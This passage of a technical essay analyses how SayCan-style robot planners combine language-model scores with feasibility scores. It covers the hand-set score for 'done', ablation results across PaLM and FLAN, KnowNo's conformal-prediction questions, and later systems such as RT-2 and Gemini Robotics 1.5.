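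Their feasibility score comes from a text classifier trained on the same expert plans, whereas SayCan's comes from a robot's attempts. During training, the step that the expert took next is the positive example. The negative examples include steps that the expert took at other times, some of which may also have been possible at that moment. So the score probably reflects some of the expert's ordering as well as feasibility, which makes its role less distinct from that of the language score.

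The table shows how many plans out of 100 reached the goal with Vicuna, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. In the last two columns, the program kept the three best partial plans at each step instead of one.

| Test | Language only | Language × feasibility | All three factors | Language × feasibility, three plans | All three factors, three plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 48 | 48 | 50 | 68 | 70 |
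| Blocks in bowls | 51 | 52 | 54 | 52 | 56 |
| Fetching objects (BabyAI) | 62 | 81 | 88 | 94 | 94 |
| Household tasks (VirtualHome) | 32 | 49 | 52 | 52 | 53 |

When the program kept one plan, the payoff factor added between two and seven successes. Keeping three plans helped more in the Tower of Hanoi and BabyAI tests, even without the payoff factor. The factor also helped keep plans short, as the locked-door example suggests. With one plan kept, it raised the number of plans that matched the expert's length from 40 to 48 for blocks in bowls, and from 23 to 29 for household tasks.

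When scores are multiplied, a badly trained factor affects the result as much as a good one. Hazra and colleagues also tested the task of putting blocks in bowls with new colours and longer tasks, using a different language model, Flan-T5. The language model alone reached the goal 94 times out of 100. Multiplying by the feasibility score cut this to 26, and multiplying by payoff as well cut it to 18. They suspect that the two trained factors didn't generalize to the new conditions. In the familiar version of the test, Flan-T5 reached the goal 96 times with or without them.

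In another test, a list that always contained the correct next step and two distractors replaced the language model's suggestions. When the planner used language and feasibility scores to choose steps, this change raised success in the Tower of Hanoi test from 48 to 88. No rule for combining scores can choose a step that the language model didn't suggest. SayCan avoids this problem by scoring every skill on its list.

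### Asking the user to choose

Under all of these rules, the program picks one option, even if the runner-up scores almost as high. In KnowNo, Ren and colleagues' method, the robot asks the user when more than one option remains plausible.

Ren and colleagues avoid scoring options by the probability of a whole sentence, because that probability depends heavily on length and performed poorly in their tests. Instead, the language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a probability for each letter. Every answer is a single token, so a long description is no longer at a disadvantage.

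The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold by a method called conformal prediction, using example situations in which they have labeled the correct option. Suppose they have 400 examples and want the correct option to be among those kept at least 85% of the time. In the basic version of the method, they choose the highest threshold that the correct option reaches in at least 341 of the 400 examples, which is slightly more than 85% to allow for the limited number of examples. In practice, they require a slightly higher count so that they can reuse the same examples for new situations.

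If the threshold were 0.2, and the request for something crunchy gave the chips 0.55, the apple 0.30 and an energy bar 0.10, the robot would ask the user to choose between the chips and the apple. If only one option reached the threshold, the robot would go ahead without asking. The 85% is an average over situations like those in the examples. It doesn't hold for each request, and it depends on the user answering correctly.

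Ren and colleagues tested ambiguous requests like the one about the bowl in an office kitchen with a counter, a drawer and three waste bins. In another request, an apple and a bottle of water are on the counter, and the user says "it is rotten" and asks the robot to dispose of it. Without help, the robot planned 62% of the requests correctly and carried out 51%. With KnowNo, those figures rose to 87% and 76%, but the robot asked for help in 67% of cases. A simpler way of choosing which options to keep needed help in 81% of cases to reach the same planning success rate.

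The robot asked for help often, though the team had deliberately made the requests ambiguous. When it sorted toy food by a person's partly unstated preferences, a task with several steps, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. A weaker language model leads to more questions. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E, whichever options they labelled, and with it the planner asked for help in 86% of the kitchen cases. It still planned 87% of them correctly, because the threshold adapts to the model's faults and the user's help compensates for them.

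When the robot asks, the user decides part of the plan that the language model would otherwise have decided by a narrow margin. This gives some protection against harm, since the user can rule out the metal bowl, but only if both bowls reach the threshold. If the model is confidently wrong and only the metal bowl reaches the threshold, the robot doesn't ask.

KnowNo improves on only one of SayCan's two factors, the language score. Ren and colleagues say its main limitation is that it assumes the robot can carry out whatever the language model proposes, and they hope to account for the uncertainty of the robot's skills in the threshold. For now, a user who answered "chips" would be relying on a grasp that fails six times in ten, and the robot's question would not have included that failure rate.

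## When the robot stops: the hand-set score for "done"

A planner that picks one step at a time also needs a way to stop. SayCan adds "done" to its list of skills, so "done" needs an affordance score too, but a value function can't give it a useful one.

Success is hard to define for "done". If it means only that the robot stops, its probability is always 1. If it means that the user has everything they asked for, the probability depends on the instruction, which the affordance score doesn't take as an input. Ahn and colleagues set the score to 0.1 by hand, which they say makes sure that the plan ends when no feasible skill is left to choose.

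The robot should almost never run out of feasible steps in the literal sense, because driving somewhere scores close to 1 for feasibility from anywhere in the kitchen. Suppose a user asks the robot to mop the floor, and PaLM gives 0.15 to "done" and 0.02 to "go to the table", which is 2 metres away. Multiplying these by their feasibility scores of 0.1 and 0.98 gives 0.015 and 0.0196, so the robot drives to the table. In practice, a plan ends when PaLM gives every feasible step a low enough score compared with "done".

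### A factor of ten

Write *L* for a language score, *A* for an affordance score and *c* for the constant given to "done". The robot stops when

$$c \cdot L_{\text{done}} > \max_{k} \; L_k A_k$$

where *k* runs over all the other skills. With *c* = 0.1, the language score for "done" has to be more than ten times the best remaining product. If the best remaining step is an uncertain grasp with an affordance score of 0.5, "done" needs only five times that step's language score.

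In a hypothetical example, a user has asked for two sodas and the robot has just delivered a coke. PaLM gives "done" a language score of 0.80 and "find a pepsi" 0.12. The pepsi is 5 metres away, so "find a pepsi" has an affordance score of 0.95 and a combined score of 0.12 × 0.95 = 0.114.

| Constant for "done" | "done" | "find a pepsi" | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no discount) | 0.800 | 0.114 | Stops |
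| 0.2 (Google's notebook) | 0.160 | 0.114 | Stops |
| 0.1 (kitchen robot) | 0.080 | 0.114 | Fetches the pepsi |

The hand-set score of 0.2 for "done()" comes from Google's tabletop notebook, reposted as *use knowledge and ground truth to improve reliability of LMM generated contents*. Every available move in the notebook has an affordance score of exactly 1, so the planner picks "done()" only when its language score is more than five times that of the best move.

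The language scores of "done" and any other step can't add up to more than 1. So with the discount on "done", the kitchen robot can't stop if a fully feasible step has a language score above 1/11, or about 0.09, even if PaLM assigns all the remaining probability to "done". In the notebook, the threshold is 1/6.

The limit changes when several steps would do equally well. Suppose PaLM gives "done" a probability *q* and splits the rest evenly among *m* fully feasible steps. The robot then stops when

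$$q > \frac{1}{1 + c\,m}$$

With one good way to continue and *c* = 0.1, the robot stops only if PaLM gives "done" a probability of at least about 91%. This threshold falls when there are more good ways to continue, because the remaining probability is split among them. For example, one of the paper's test requests is for two different sodas. After the robot delivers the coke, the kitchen still has four other kinds, so the threshold is 71%. If the user had named the second soda, it would be about 91%, though the errand is the same length. With ten equally good ways to continue, the threshold is 50%, because the ten-way split exactly offsets the low score for "done".

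The multiplication works only with probabilities, not their logarithms. *CAPE* (2022), a paper on planners that correct their own failed steps, uses SayCan as a baseline and describes its score as the product of the "log probability and affordance". That is probably shorthand, because log probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by 0.1 raises it. The discount would then make the robot more likely to stop, and an impossible grasp would get a score of 0, the highest possible. Google's notebook converts the logarithms back to probabilities before multiplying.

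### Early stops

When a user asked the real robot for two sodas, PaLM gave high scores to both coke and pepsi. The robot could have stopped after delivering the coke, and Ahn and colleagues credit the affordance rating with overcoming this "potential early termination". The learned value function probably had little to do with it, because the choice was presumably between "find a pepsi" and "done". The designers set the affordance scores for both by hand, using a distance rule for "find a pepsi" and a fixed 0.1 for "done".

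In another run, the robot completed a nine-step plan but nearly stopped at step five. Nine steps are enough for two four-step errands and "done", so step five probably comes just after the first delivery. The plan by then looks much like a finished plan in PaLM's prompt examples, most of which involve a single object.

The Google Research demonstration also includes a nine-step plan to bring water and an apple to a user who has just exercised. At step five, "find an apple" has a combined score of 1.00 and "done" has 0.00. The display shows two decimals, so "done" was below 0.005. Without the discount, it would still have been below 0.05, and the robot would still have gone back for the apple. In this variant, PaLM had already written that it would bring both items, which probably made an early "done" very unlikely.

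Other plans did stop too soon. The paper's 15 long requests include fetching several items and clearing a table. SayCan planned 11 of them correctly, and Ahn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to early stopping, such as bringing one object but not the second. Four failures are thin evidence, but the pattern makes sense because a request with four errands has three points at which "done" could score highest too early. If the chance at each were 10%, the robot would stop short on about 27% of such requests.

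The paper credits the affordance rating when the robot went back for the pepsi, but attributes the robot's stopping after one object to early termination by the language model. Both results come from comparing the score for "done" with the scores for the other skills. With PaLM's scores unchanged, a constant of 0.05 for "done" might have prevented some of the failures, and a constant of 0.2 might have ended the soda errand early. Calling an early stop a language model error therefore assumes that the constant was set correctly.

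With a lower constant, the robot may continue when it should stop. Suppose a user asks for one coke. After the delivery, PaLM gives "done" 0.90 and "find a pepsi" 0.06, and the pepsi is again 5 metres away. With the constant at 0.1, the products are 0.090 and 0.057, and the robot stops. At 0.05, the product for "done" drops to 0.045, and the robot goes to find a pepsi the user didn't request. In the replica kitchen, SayCan planned all 15 single-skill requests correctly at 0.1, and each of those plans had to stop after one step. The robot didn't stop too late on these shortest requests, which suggests there may have been room to lower the constant a little.

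The published plan for the spill is hard to explain with these constants, because it goes straight from "bring it to you" to "done" without putting the sponge down. "Put down the sponge" has a fixed affordance score of 1.0, so "done" could win only if PaLM scored it more than ten times as high. But in the prompt examples, "put down" nearly always follows "bring it to you", and in Google's demonstration of a similar request, "put down the sponge" wins at this point by 1.00 to 0.01. The robot may have been using different constants when it produced the spill plan.

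### Skills the robot has already completed

A second problem with discounting "done" is that the robot may repeat a step it has just finished. Suppose the robot has delivered an apple, and PaLM gives "done" 0.80 and "put down the apple" 0.09. The discount lowers "done" to 0.080, while "put down the apple" stays at 0.090 because its affordance score is fixed at 1.0. The robot then tries to release an apple it no longer holds. The program adds the repeated step to the text and scores the list again. Text2Motion's tests showed that language scores can favour recently mentioned skills, so the robot could keep repeating the step for some time.

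Ahn and colleagues prevent this by capping the affordance score of any skill that the robot has already completed or that would have no effect. "Put down the apple" can then no longer get the highest score, and "done" has to outscore only the steps that would change something.

The cap can't be permanent, though. The robot has to perform "bring it to you" once for each item, so the plan for water and an apple includes it at steps three and seven. A request to throw away two cokes requires "find a coke can" and "pick up the coke can" twice each. If completing a skill ruled it out for good, the robot couldn't finish either task. The cap presumably lifts once the robot's situation changes, but the paper doesn't describe how.

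Google's notebook has no such rule and instead limits the plan to five steps. The program computes the affordance scores once, from an image of the starting scene, and chooses the whole plan before the arm moves. Moving the red block to the top left corner keeps its score of 1 after the program has chosen it, so only GPT-3's language score makes a repeat less likely. The notebook's standard request, to put four blocks in different corners, uses all five steps: four moves and "done()". One repeated move would leave no room for "done()", and a second would leave a block where it was.

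Designers still use both kinds of rule. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) limits the number of skills a robot may use and the number of times it may call its planner, because a language model can't be relied on to find a plan whenever one exists. *HODAgent* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, puts its rule against repetition in the prompt. If the model keeps repeating the same action and nothing changes, it has to get new evidence, try something materially different, finish, or report what is blocking it.

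### Finishing and giving up

SayCan uses "done" both when the robot has completed the task and when it gives up. Ahn and colleagues chose the constant feasibility score for "done" to handle the second case, in which the robot has run out of feasible steps. PaLM's score for "done" mostly reflects prompt examples in which the task is complete. When the robot stops, its output doesn't show whether it finished the task or gave up.

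Newer systems often distinguish finishing from giving up. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of models that control robot arms by writing code, the model calls "done" when it has finished or can't proceed, and also reports whether it thinks it succeeded. OpenAI's Astra ended 72 of 75 attempts this way, while Anthropic's Opus did so in 63 or 54, depending on the software around it. Sixty-nine attempts ended without this report because they reached a budget limit, which is also a constant.

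*ICLWorld* (2026) lets its robot agents either declare a task complete or give up. Among failed runs, GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% and wrongly declared the task complete in 24%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 55% and 45%. SayCan would have ended all of these runs with "done", because it has no separate way to give up.

Some designers don't score "done". *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, a 2022 paper on simulated households, ends the plan when the best remaining step scores below a fixed cutoff. That comes closer to the purpose Ahn and colleagues gave for their 0.1, but the designers still have to choose the cutoff. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) trains a network to detect when each skill is complete, and the plan ends after the last skill on a list, though finishing the list doesn't guarantee that the task has succeeded.

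Lin and colleagues compared SayCan's way of stopping, which scores a "stop" skill, with an alternative. In the alternative, the language model first writes the goal in a form that a program can check, such as a particular box being on a rack, and planning ends when the predicted state meets that goal. They ran the greedy version of their planner with each method on six tasks, ten times per task. Stopping at the predicted goal gave a 10% higher success rate than scoring "stop". It also takes one call to the language model instead of one per step, and a person can read the goal before the robot moves.

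Scoring "stop" is more flexible, however. Agia gives the example of stocking two boxes onto a rack, where either the red and blue boxes or the yellow and cyan ones would do. A written goal has to list such alternatives in a fixed format, while a score for "stop" could in theory reflect any goal that language can express. *General-Purpose Robotic Navigation via LVLM-Orchestrated Perception, Reasoning, and Acting*, a 2025 paper, tries a compromise in which the model writes its stopping conditions beforehand in ordinary language. For example, if someone asks whether there is a window near the bed, the robot shouldn't answer after checking only one side.

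### What the constant adds to persistence

In the invented case above, whether the robot goes back for a pepsi after bringing a coke depends on the constant. With 0.1 it goes back, and with 0.2 it doesn't, although PaLM, the kitchen and the request are the same. The second trip can look like a sign that the robot wants to complete the order, because people often take persistence as evidence of a goal. But halving the constant has the same effect on stopping as doubling the language score of every remaining step, so an observer who counted return trips couldn't tell a change in the model from a change in the constant.

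The constant can't direct the robot toward a particular goal, though, because it is the same whether the user asks for one soda or two. If the robot stops after one can in the first case and goes back for another in the second, the difference has to come from how PaLM responds to the user's words, with help from the prompt examples. Fetching the second soda also has to score well against the other steps. Setting the constant to 0 would make the robot harder to stop, but no more committed to the request. It would never choose "done", so after delivering both cans it would continue with whichever step scored highest, perhaps fetching a third soda or going to the table.

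The experiments suggest that the constant seldom determined whether the planner got a long request right. When Ahn and colleagues had the planner choose by language score alone, which presumably also removed the discount on "done", it got ten of the 15 right instead of 11. A direct test would rerun those requests with several constants and the same language scores, but the paper doesn't report one.

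How long the robot keeps going also depends more on the written plan than on the result. If the robot drops a pepsi, the text still lists it as delivered, so PaLM will probably still favour "done". *HODAgent* addresses this with a separate review at the end, which treats completed subtasks as attempts and can return one more task if the original request isn't finished. In SayCan, a lower constant might send the robot on another trip, but it wouldn't give PaLM any information about the can on the floor.

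## What the experiments show about each part's contribution

Ahn and colleagues replaced SayCan's language model, removed the affordance scores, and ran the robot with no planner, each time counting how many instructions succeeded. They never reran SayCan with a different score for "done".

### 101 instructions in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues wrote or collected 101 instructions in seven families, each family meant to test one thing. Six families have 15 instructions each, and the seventh, in which the right plan depends on where the robot is and what it is holding, has 11. One family serves as a control for another by spelling out errands that the other describes indirectly. For example, "restock the rice chips on the far counter" becomes "pick up the rice chips and move it to the far counter". If a planner fails only on the indirect version, it has trouble with the wording.

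Some of the requests came from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. They read a description of an event, such as an apple being moved in front of them, and wrote what they would have asked a robot to do.

Three people judged each plan, and it counted as correct if at least two of them thought it could fulfill the instruction. Three people also watched the robot carry out the task, and the attempt counted as a success if at least two of them thought it had succeeded.

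In the replica kitchen, SayCan with PaLM planned 84% of the instructions correctly and carried out 74%. In the real kitchen, it planned 81% and carried out 60%. The published real-kitchen results for the seven instruction families add up to 80 correct plans and 59 successful executions, or 79% and 58%, so the printed totals seem slightly too high.

The robot carried out 75 of its 85 correct plans in the replica. It failed more often on long tasks, planning 11 of 15 correctly and carrying out seven. Small failure rates add up over a long plan. A robot with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish an eight-step plan about two thirds of the time.

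### Removing or replacing one part

The table compares planning in the replica kitchen. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate, based on each count.

| Planner | Correct plans out of 101 | Planning success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM with affordance scores (SayCan) | 85 | 84% | 76–90% |
| PaLM writing freely, matched to the skill list | 75 | 74% | 65–82% |
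| FLAN with affordance scores | 71 | 70% | 61–78% |
| PaLM, language scores only | 68 | 67% | 58–76% |
| FLAN, language scores only | 38 | 38% | 29–47% |

The 74% for free writing is a planning rate, and it matches SayCan's execution rate only by coincidence. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that free writing did as well as the full system, which produced ten more correct plans.

Without the affordance scores, the PaLM version produced 17 fewer successful plans. The reduced planner picks the skill with the highest language score, so it loses the learned values for picking things up, the distance rule, the fixed 1.0 for putting things down and the discount on "done". The drop combines the effects of all four, and no experiment separates the learned values from the hand-set parts to show how much the robot gained from practising its grasps.

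Letting the model write plans freely did better than having it score a fixed list by language alone, by 75 plans to 68 with PaLM and 43 to 38 with FLAN. So scoring a fixed list improved the plans only when combined with the affordance scores.

Free writing can lose the context of a request when the model's steps are matched to the robot's skills. When a user asked for a drink and a snack after a workout, the model wrote "find a drink", and the matching program turned this into "find a coke can". The sentence encoder compared only those two phrases, so it could not take the workout into account.

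### Two versions of the paper

The FLAN results come from the first version of the paper, in April 2022, and the PaLM results come from the August revision. The page for Ahn and colleagues' conference submission still shows the older success rates of 70% for planning and 61% for execution.

The language model may not be the only thing that changed between the versions. The worked examples in the two printed prompts look the same, but the later prompt opens with a sentence that places the robot in an office kitchen, which the April prompt lacks. This small difference probably can't explain 14 plans. The robot's physical abilities seem to have stayed much the same, since it carried out 87% of its correct plans with FLAN and 88% with PaLM.

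The April paper already contains the prompt-length test and the errand for two sodas, so FLAN supplied the language scores for both. With FLAN, the planner also sent the robot for a sponge when a user had spilled a coke and wanted something to clean it up, and for a fresh coke when the user wanted a replacement. The link between spills and sponges therefore isn't specific to PaLM.

According to the paper's introduction, the affordance scores nearly double performance. The change of model also explains this claim, which was true of FLAN, where the number of correct plans rose from 38 to 71. With PaLM, it rose from 68 to 85, an increase of a quarter, though the number of wrong plans roughly halved, from 33 to 16.

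Ichter and Hausman report that PaLM with affordance scores made 50% fewer errors, compared both with FLAN and with PaLM without the scores. That fits the planning results, but execution failures fell by only a third when PaLM replaced FLAN, from 39 to 26. Everyday Robots announced a "26% increase" in the ability to plan long tasks, which is the difference between 47% and 73%, or four more instructions out of 15.

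### Which requests suffered

The totals hide large differences between the families. This table gives the number of correct plans in each, again in the replica kitchen.

| Kind of instruction | Number | PaLM, both scores | PaLM, language only | FLAN, both scores | FLAN, language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill is enough | 15 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| Objects or places described indirectly | 15 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
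| Actions described indirectly | 15 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Steps spelled out by the user | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 3 |
| Answer depends on the robot's situation | 11 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Requests from members of the public | 15 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Many steps | 15 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

When the right plan depended on the robot's situation, removing the affordance scores cut the success rate from 64% to 18%, while replacing PaLM with FLAN left it at 64%. The list of instructions suggests why. "Put the coke can down on the far counter" appears four times, with the robot starting in different places and sometimes already holding the can. A planner that uses only language scores, however good its language model, gets the same text each time and so produces the same plan, which can't suit all four situations.

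The affordance scores didn't solve all of these cases either. In the FLAN version, the robot failed when it was already holding the sponge it was asked to put on the near counter. It also failed on "I left something on the table, can you throw it away?", which requires it to find out what was left.

For requests with many steps, by contrast, replacing PaLM with FLAN cut the success rate from 73% to 47%, while removing the affordance scores from the PaLM version cut it only to 67%. PaLM apparently kept track of a long task mostly from the text, which lists the request and the steps already chosen. Affordance scores can still matter on long tasks, since with FLAN they raised the number of correct plans from three to seven.

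The most surprising result is in the row where the user spelled out the steps. Without affordance scores, FLAN planned only three of these 15 instructions correctly. One plausible reason is that a request beginning "pick up the sponge" raises the language score of that skill before the robot has found a sponge. The affordance score would block the grasp until the sponge was within reach, and FLAN with both scores got all 15 right. PaLM got 14 with or without affordance scores, so it may have learned from the prompt examples to find an object before grasping it. If so, this part of the plan came from the language model in the PaLM system and from the affordance scores in the FLAN system.

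The control family gives cleaner evidence about the language model. FLAN correctly planned 15 of the spelled-out instructions and 12 of the indirect ones, while PaLM correctly planned 14 of the spelled-out instructions and 15 of the indirect ones. Indirect wording made planning harder for FLAN but apparently not for PaLM.

### How much the small samples can support

The uncertainty is large because each family has only 11 to 15 instructions. For requests that depend on the robot's situation, seven correct plans out of 11 give a 95% interval of 35% to 85%, and two out of 11 give 5% to 48%. For long tasks, the intervals are 48% to 89% for SayCan, 42% to 85% without affordance scores, and 25% to 70% with FLAN.

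Comparing the planners instruction by instruction would be more sensitive, since they were all given the same list. But even if the only plans to change were the five situation-dependent ones that went wrong without affordance scores, all five would change in the same direction by chance about one time in 16. The result is more credible than it would be on the statistics alone, because FLAN showed the same drop from seven to two and the drop has a clear mechanism.

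The totals are more reliable. Even under the least favourable pairing the counts allow, chance would produce a difference of 17 plans about 2% of the time, and the 14-plan difference between PaLM and FLAN about 5% of the time.

These calculations also treat the instructions as separate tests, though some are nearly identical. The April list includes both "throw away the jalapeno chips" and "throw away jalapeno chips". FLAN planned the first correctly and failed on the second. "Pick up the apple and move it to the trash" appears twice in the same family.

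Repeating a test can change the result too. Ahn and colleagues ran 46 of the April instructions in both kitchens, and for five of them the plan succeeded in one kitchen and failed in the other. The plan for "Release the coke can", for instance, failed in the replica but succeeded in the real kitchen. Differences of one or two plans within a family of instructions therefore mean little. The April paper also shows photographs of the robot bringing water and an apple to someone who has just exercised, but its results list that request as a planning failure. The photographs presumably come from another run.

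### The robot without a planner

In two further experiments, Ahn and colleagues removed the planner and relied on the imitation policy that moves the arm. First they gave this policy the whole instruction in place of a skill description. It failed on all 101 instructions, including "How would you pick up the coke can", which is essentially a skill description phrased as a question. The policy had learned a fixed set of commands and couldn't follow any others.

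In the second experiment, a program replaced the instruction with the most similar known command or sequence of commands. The robot carried out nine of the 15 single-skill requests and none of the other 86, or 9% overall. Similarity between sentences was a poor guide to which sequence the user needed. The failures weren't simply due to a lack of multi-step options, since the program could have chosen a sequence such as finding a coke can and then picking it up.

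These are execution rates, so the comparable SayCan figure is 74%, not 84%. They also don't isolate the language model's contribution, because the experiments removed the prompt examples, the affordance scores and the step-by-step choice along with it.

A cleaner experiment would have kept the affordance scores and given every skill the same language score. From the same starting position, the robot would presumably do the same thing whatever the user said, and would satisfy a request only by accident.

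### Whose error was it?

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. In one clear affordance error, the robot approached the counter twice for a bag of chips, but the value function didn't recognise either bag there as something the robot could pick up. In a clear language model error, the model ended a long task too early.

Other errors can't be attributed to one score alone. Suppose the right step has a language score of 0.5 and an affordance score of 0.3, for a product of 0.15, and a wrong step has scores of 0.2 and 0.9, for a product of 0.18. The robot takes the wrong step because its product is higher. Raising the right step's affordance score to 0.4 or its language score to 0.65 would have prevented this, so whoever classifies the error has to decide which score should have been different.

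Oddly, the published 65 to 35 split is also the same in both versions of the paper. Affordance errors would be 35% of FLAN's 30 errors, or about ten, and 35% of PaLM's 16 errors, or about six. If both figures are right, a better language model removed around four affordance errors. It could do so because a higher language score for the right step can make up for a poor affordance score. But the team may also have carried the old percentages over. Neither 16 nor 30 errors can be divided 65 to 35 in whole numbers, so the split may come from a different set of runs.

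### Dividing the credit

The ablations can't be used to assign the language model a percentage of SayCan's success, as the four combinations of model and scores show. FLAN with language scores alone produced 38 correct plans, and PaLM with both language and feasibility scores produced 85. This gain of 47 comes from changing both the model and the scores.

| Order of the changes | Gain from affordance scores | Gain from PaLM |
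|---|---|---|
| Affordance scores first, then PaLM | 33 | 14 |
| PaLM first, then affordance scores | 17 | 30 |

The affordance scores account for 70% of the gain when they are added first and 36% when they are added second. Both figures are correct. They differ because some mistakes, such as reaching for an object before finding it, disappear with either change, so their removal is counted toward whichever change is added first.

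The Shapley value, a standard compromise from game theory, averages each part's contribution over all the orders in which the parts can be added. Here it assigns 25 plans to the affordance scores and 22 to the change of model. These figures still depend on using FLAN as the starting point. If the comparison started instead from a planner with no language scores, which would get almost nothing right, the language model's share would be much larger.

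The same difficulty arises within a single decision, because the part that explains the robot's choice depends on which rejected skill one compares it with. In the invented example of fetching an apple, the language model scored "pick up the apple" higher than "find an apple", but the affordance scores made "find an apple" win. "Find an apple" also beat "find a sponge", entirely because of the language scores, since both skills were equally feasible.

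### Correct plans and where they come from

The raters judged whether a plan would satisfy the user, not where the plan came from. If one planner answered "bring me a snack" with an apple and another with a bag of chips, both plans would count as correct. Replacing the language model could therefore change what the robot fetches on every open-ended request without changing the success rate. A plan can also have the right aim and still be wrong, as when the robot brings the first of two sodas and stops.

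An ablation also can't measure the effect of anything it leaves in place. The three planners that used affordance scores or language scores with PaLM all chose from the same skill list, with a prompt the designers had written. Nobody tested SayCan on the robot with a different exponent on the language score, a different cutoff for grasping or a different constant for "done". The results therefore don't show how much the designers contributed to these plans, and that contribution could be large.

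A more informative experiment would record every step the planner chose and every score it computed. Researchers could then change one constant, recompute the products and count how often the first step changed, the object changed or the plan ended sooner. They could test the first step without moving the robot again, but later steps would need new runs or a simulator, because a different choice leaves the robot in a different place.

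### Other teams' versions of SayCan

Several teams have rebuilt SayCan as a baseline, but they usually replaced the learned value function. *LLM-Planner* (2022) tested SayCan in ALFRED, a simulated household, with GPT-3 as the language model and scoring code from Google's release. *LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble* (2024) used VirtualHome and defined the value function from data about the objects in the scene, which narrowed the list of actions for the language model. Results from such versions reflect the action list and the language scores more than anything a robot learned about its own grasps.

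*CAPE* gave its VirtualHome version of SayCan perfect knowledge of which actions were possible, and also tested a noisier version that misjudged 6% of them at random. The 6% comes from multiplying the kitchen robot's 16% planning failure rate by the 35% of those failures attributed to affordance errors. But that product is a share of whole plans, and *CAPE* applied it to individual skills. With up to 1,500 candidate skills at each step, up to about 90 would be misjudged each time. A five-step plan would have a 27% chance that at least one of its correct steps was wrongly marked impossible. The noisy version is therefore probably much less accurate than the kitchen robot's affordance scores.

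Published success rates for rebuilt versions of SayCan vary a lot. The variant that Lin and colleagues tested did badly on tasks in which an early grip could spoil a later step. In Hazra and colleagues' tests, adding a feasibility score produced 17 more successful plans out of 100 in VirtualHome but made no difference in Tower of Hanoi. The VirtualHome gain is close to the one Google's team found with PaLM, although the feasibility score, language model and tasks were all different.

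*InteLiPlan* (2024) reuses SayCan's 101 instructions to test a new planner built on Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It reports that the system planned 83% of them correctly, almost the same as the 84% published for SayCan, which used a model more than 70 times larger. A version that relied on prompting Mistral reached 59%, and some of its plans sent the robot to a store even though the prompt said it was working in a home. The SayCan figure comes from the original paper, so this was not a direct comparison, but it suggests that a planner doesn't need a model of PaLM's size to handle these requests.

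*AutoGPT+P* (2024) compared ways of using information about which actions objects allow, and in its tests the benefit depended on which part of the system received that information. Adding it to the language model's prompt made the results worse, contrary to the paper's hypothesis. The paper's own system, which passes the same kind of information to a conventional rule-based planner, did better than the language model alone with both GPT-3 and GPT-4.

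## Where feasibility enters in later robot systems

*AutoGPT+P*'s results suggest that where a system uses feasibility information can matter as much as whether it has it. After SayCan, designers mostly stopped multiplying by a separate affordance score. They gave the language model written reports about the scene, then images, and eventually trained it to produce the robot's movements as well.

### From written reports to movements

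Inner Monologue, which a Google team released three months after SayCan, adds feedback to the language model's prompt. After each skill, a success detector adds a line recording whether the skill worked, and an object detector can add a list of what the camera shows. If the gripper misses an apple, the prompt records the miss, and the language model can score another attempt highly. On the kitchen robot, the program still multiplies language scores by affordance scores, but the language score now depends on the state of the room as well as on how well a step suits the request.

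PaLM-E, a 2023 Google model, takes images and text as input. It writes the next step as text, and separate policies carry it out. Its developers also asked it directly whether a skill was possible in a given image. On images from the kitchen robot, its answers were more accurate than a cutoff applied to a value function trained in much the same way as SayCan's. This result favours merging the language model and the value function. However, PaLM-E doesn't use these answers when it writes a plan, so its answer about whether an apple is within reach doesn't establish why it chose the apple.

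RT-2, also from 2023, is a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes images and an instruction and outputs arm movements as tokens, in the same way as words. Google DeepMind trained it on images and text from the web together with robot recordings. In one example, the robot is asked for the drink best suited to a tired person and picks up an energy drink. RT-2 has no skill list and doesn't have to name a step before moving. It assigns probabilities to its movement tokens, but a high probability for moving the gripper a few centimetres left could mean that the user wants the can on the left, that this can is easier to reach, or both.

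RT-2's movements still came from the robot recordings. Web data helped it apply those movements to new objects and requests, but didn't teach it new ones. The limits on what RT-2 could do were harder to identify than SayCan's, because they depended on the training data rather than on a list of skills written by the designers.

### A reasoning model that directs an action model

Many later systems separate planning from movement again, and Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) organise much of their survey, *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, around that division. Google DeepMind's version of the division developed from what *Gemini Robotics* (2025) calls embodied reasoning, the ability to relate objects and spatial concepts to the real world and use the result in robotics.

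*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a pair of models. An orchestrator reads the user's request and the camera images, can search the web, and writes instructions in ordinary language. A vision-language-action model carries them out. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then writes an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model breaks this into steps a few seconds long, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and may break those steps down further into written movements like "close the gripper".

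The orchestrator proposes the steps and judges when each one is complete. No component is dedicated to judging whether a step is possible. The orchestrator has to avoid impossible instructions by looking at the scene, and the action model has to handle whatever instructions it receives. The action model also makes some judgements itself. In one run, a humanoid robot grasped a tennis ball and then put it in a bag without any signal from a success detector. When a water bottle slipped from the robot's right hand and landed near its left, the model's next written thought was to pick it up with the left hand, a kind of recovery that SayCan lacked.

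Instructions can use any wording instead of coming from a skill list, but the action model still depends on its robot training data. Google DeepMind tested robots on tasks for which it had data only from a different type of robot. Models trained on one robot's data did poorly, and adding the other robots' data with a new training method helped considerably. An orchestrator can therefore write a sensible instruction that the action model hasn't been adequately trained to carry out, and the wording wouldn't show this.

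In one experiment that bears directly on where the plans come from, the team kept the action model and replaced the orchestrator. They compared two orchestrators on eight long tasks, using two kinds of two-armed robot. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and the other was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which has extra training in embodied reasoning.

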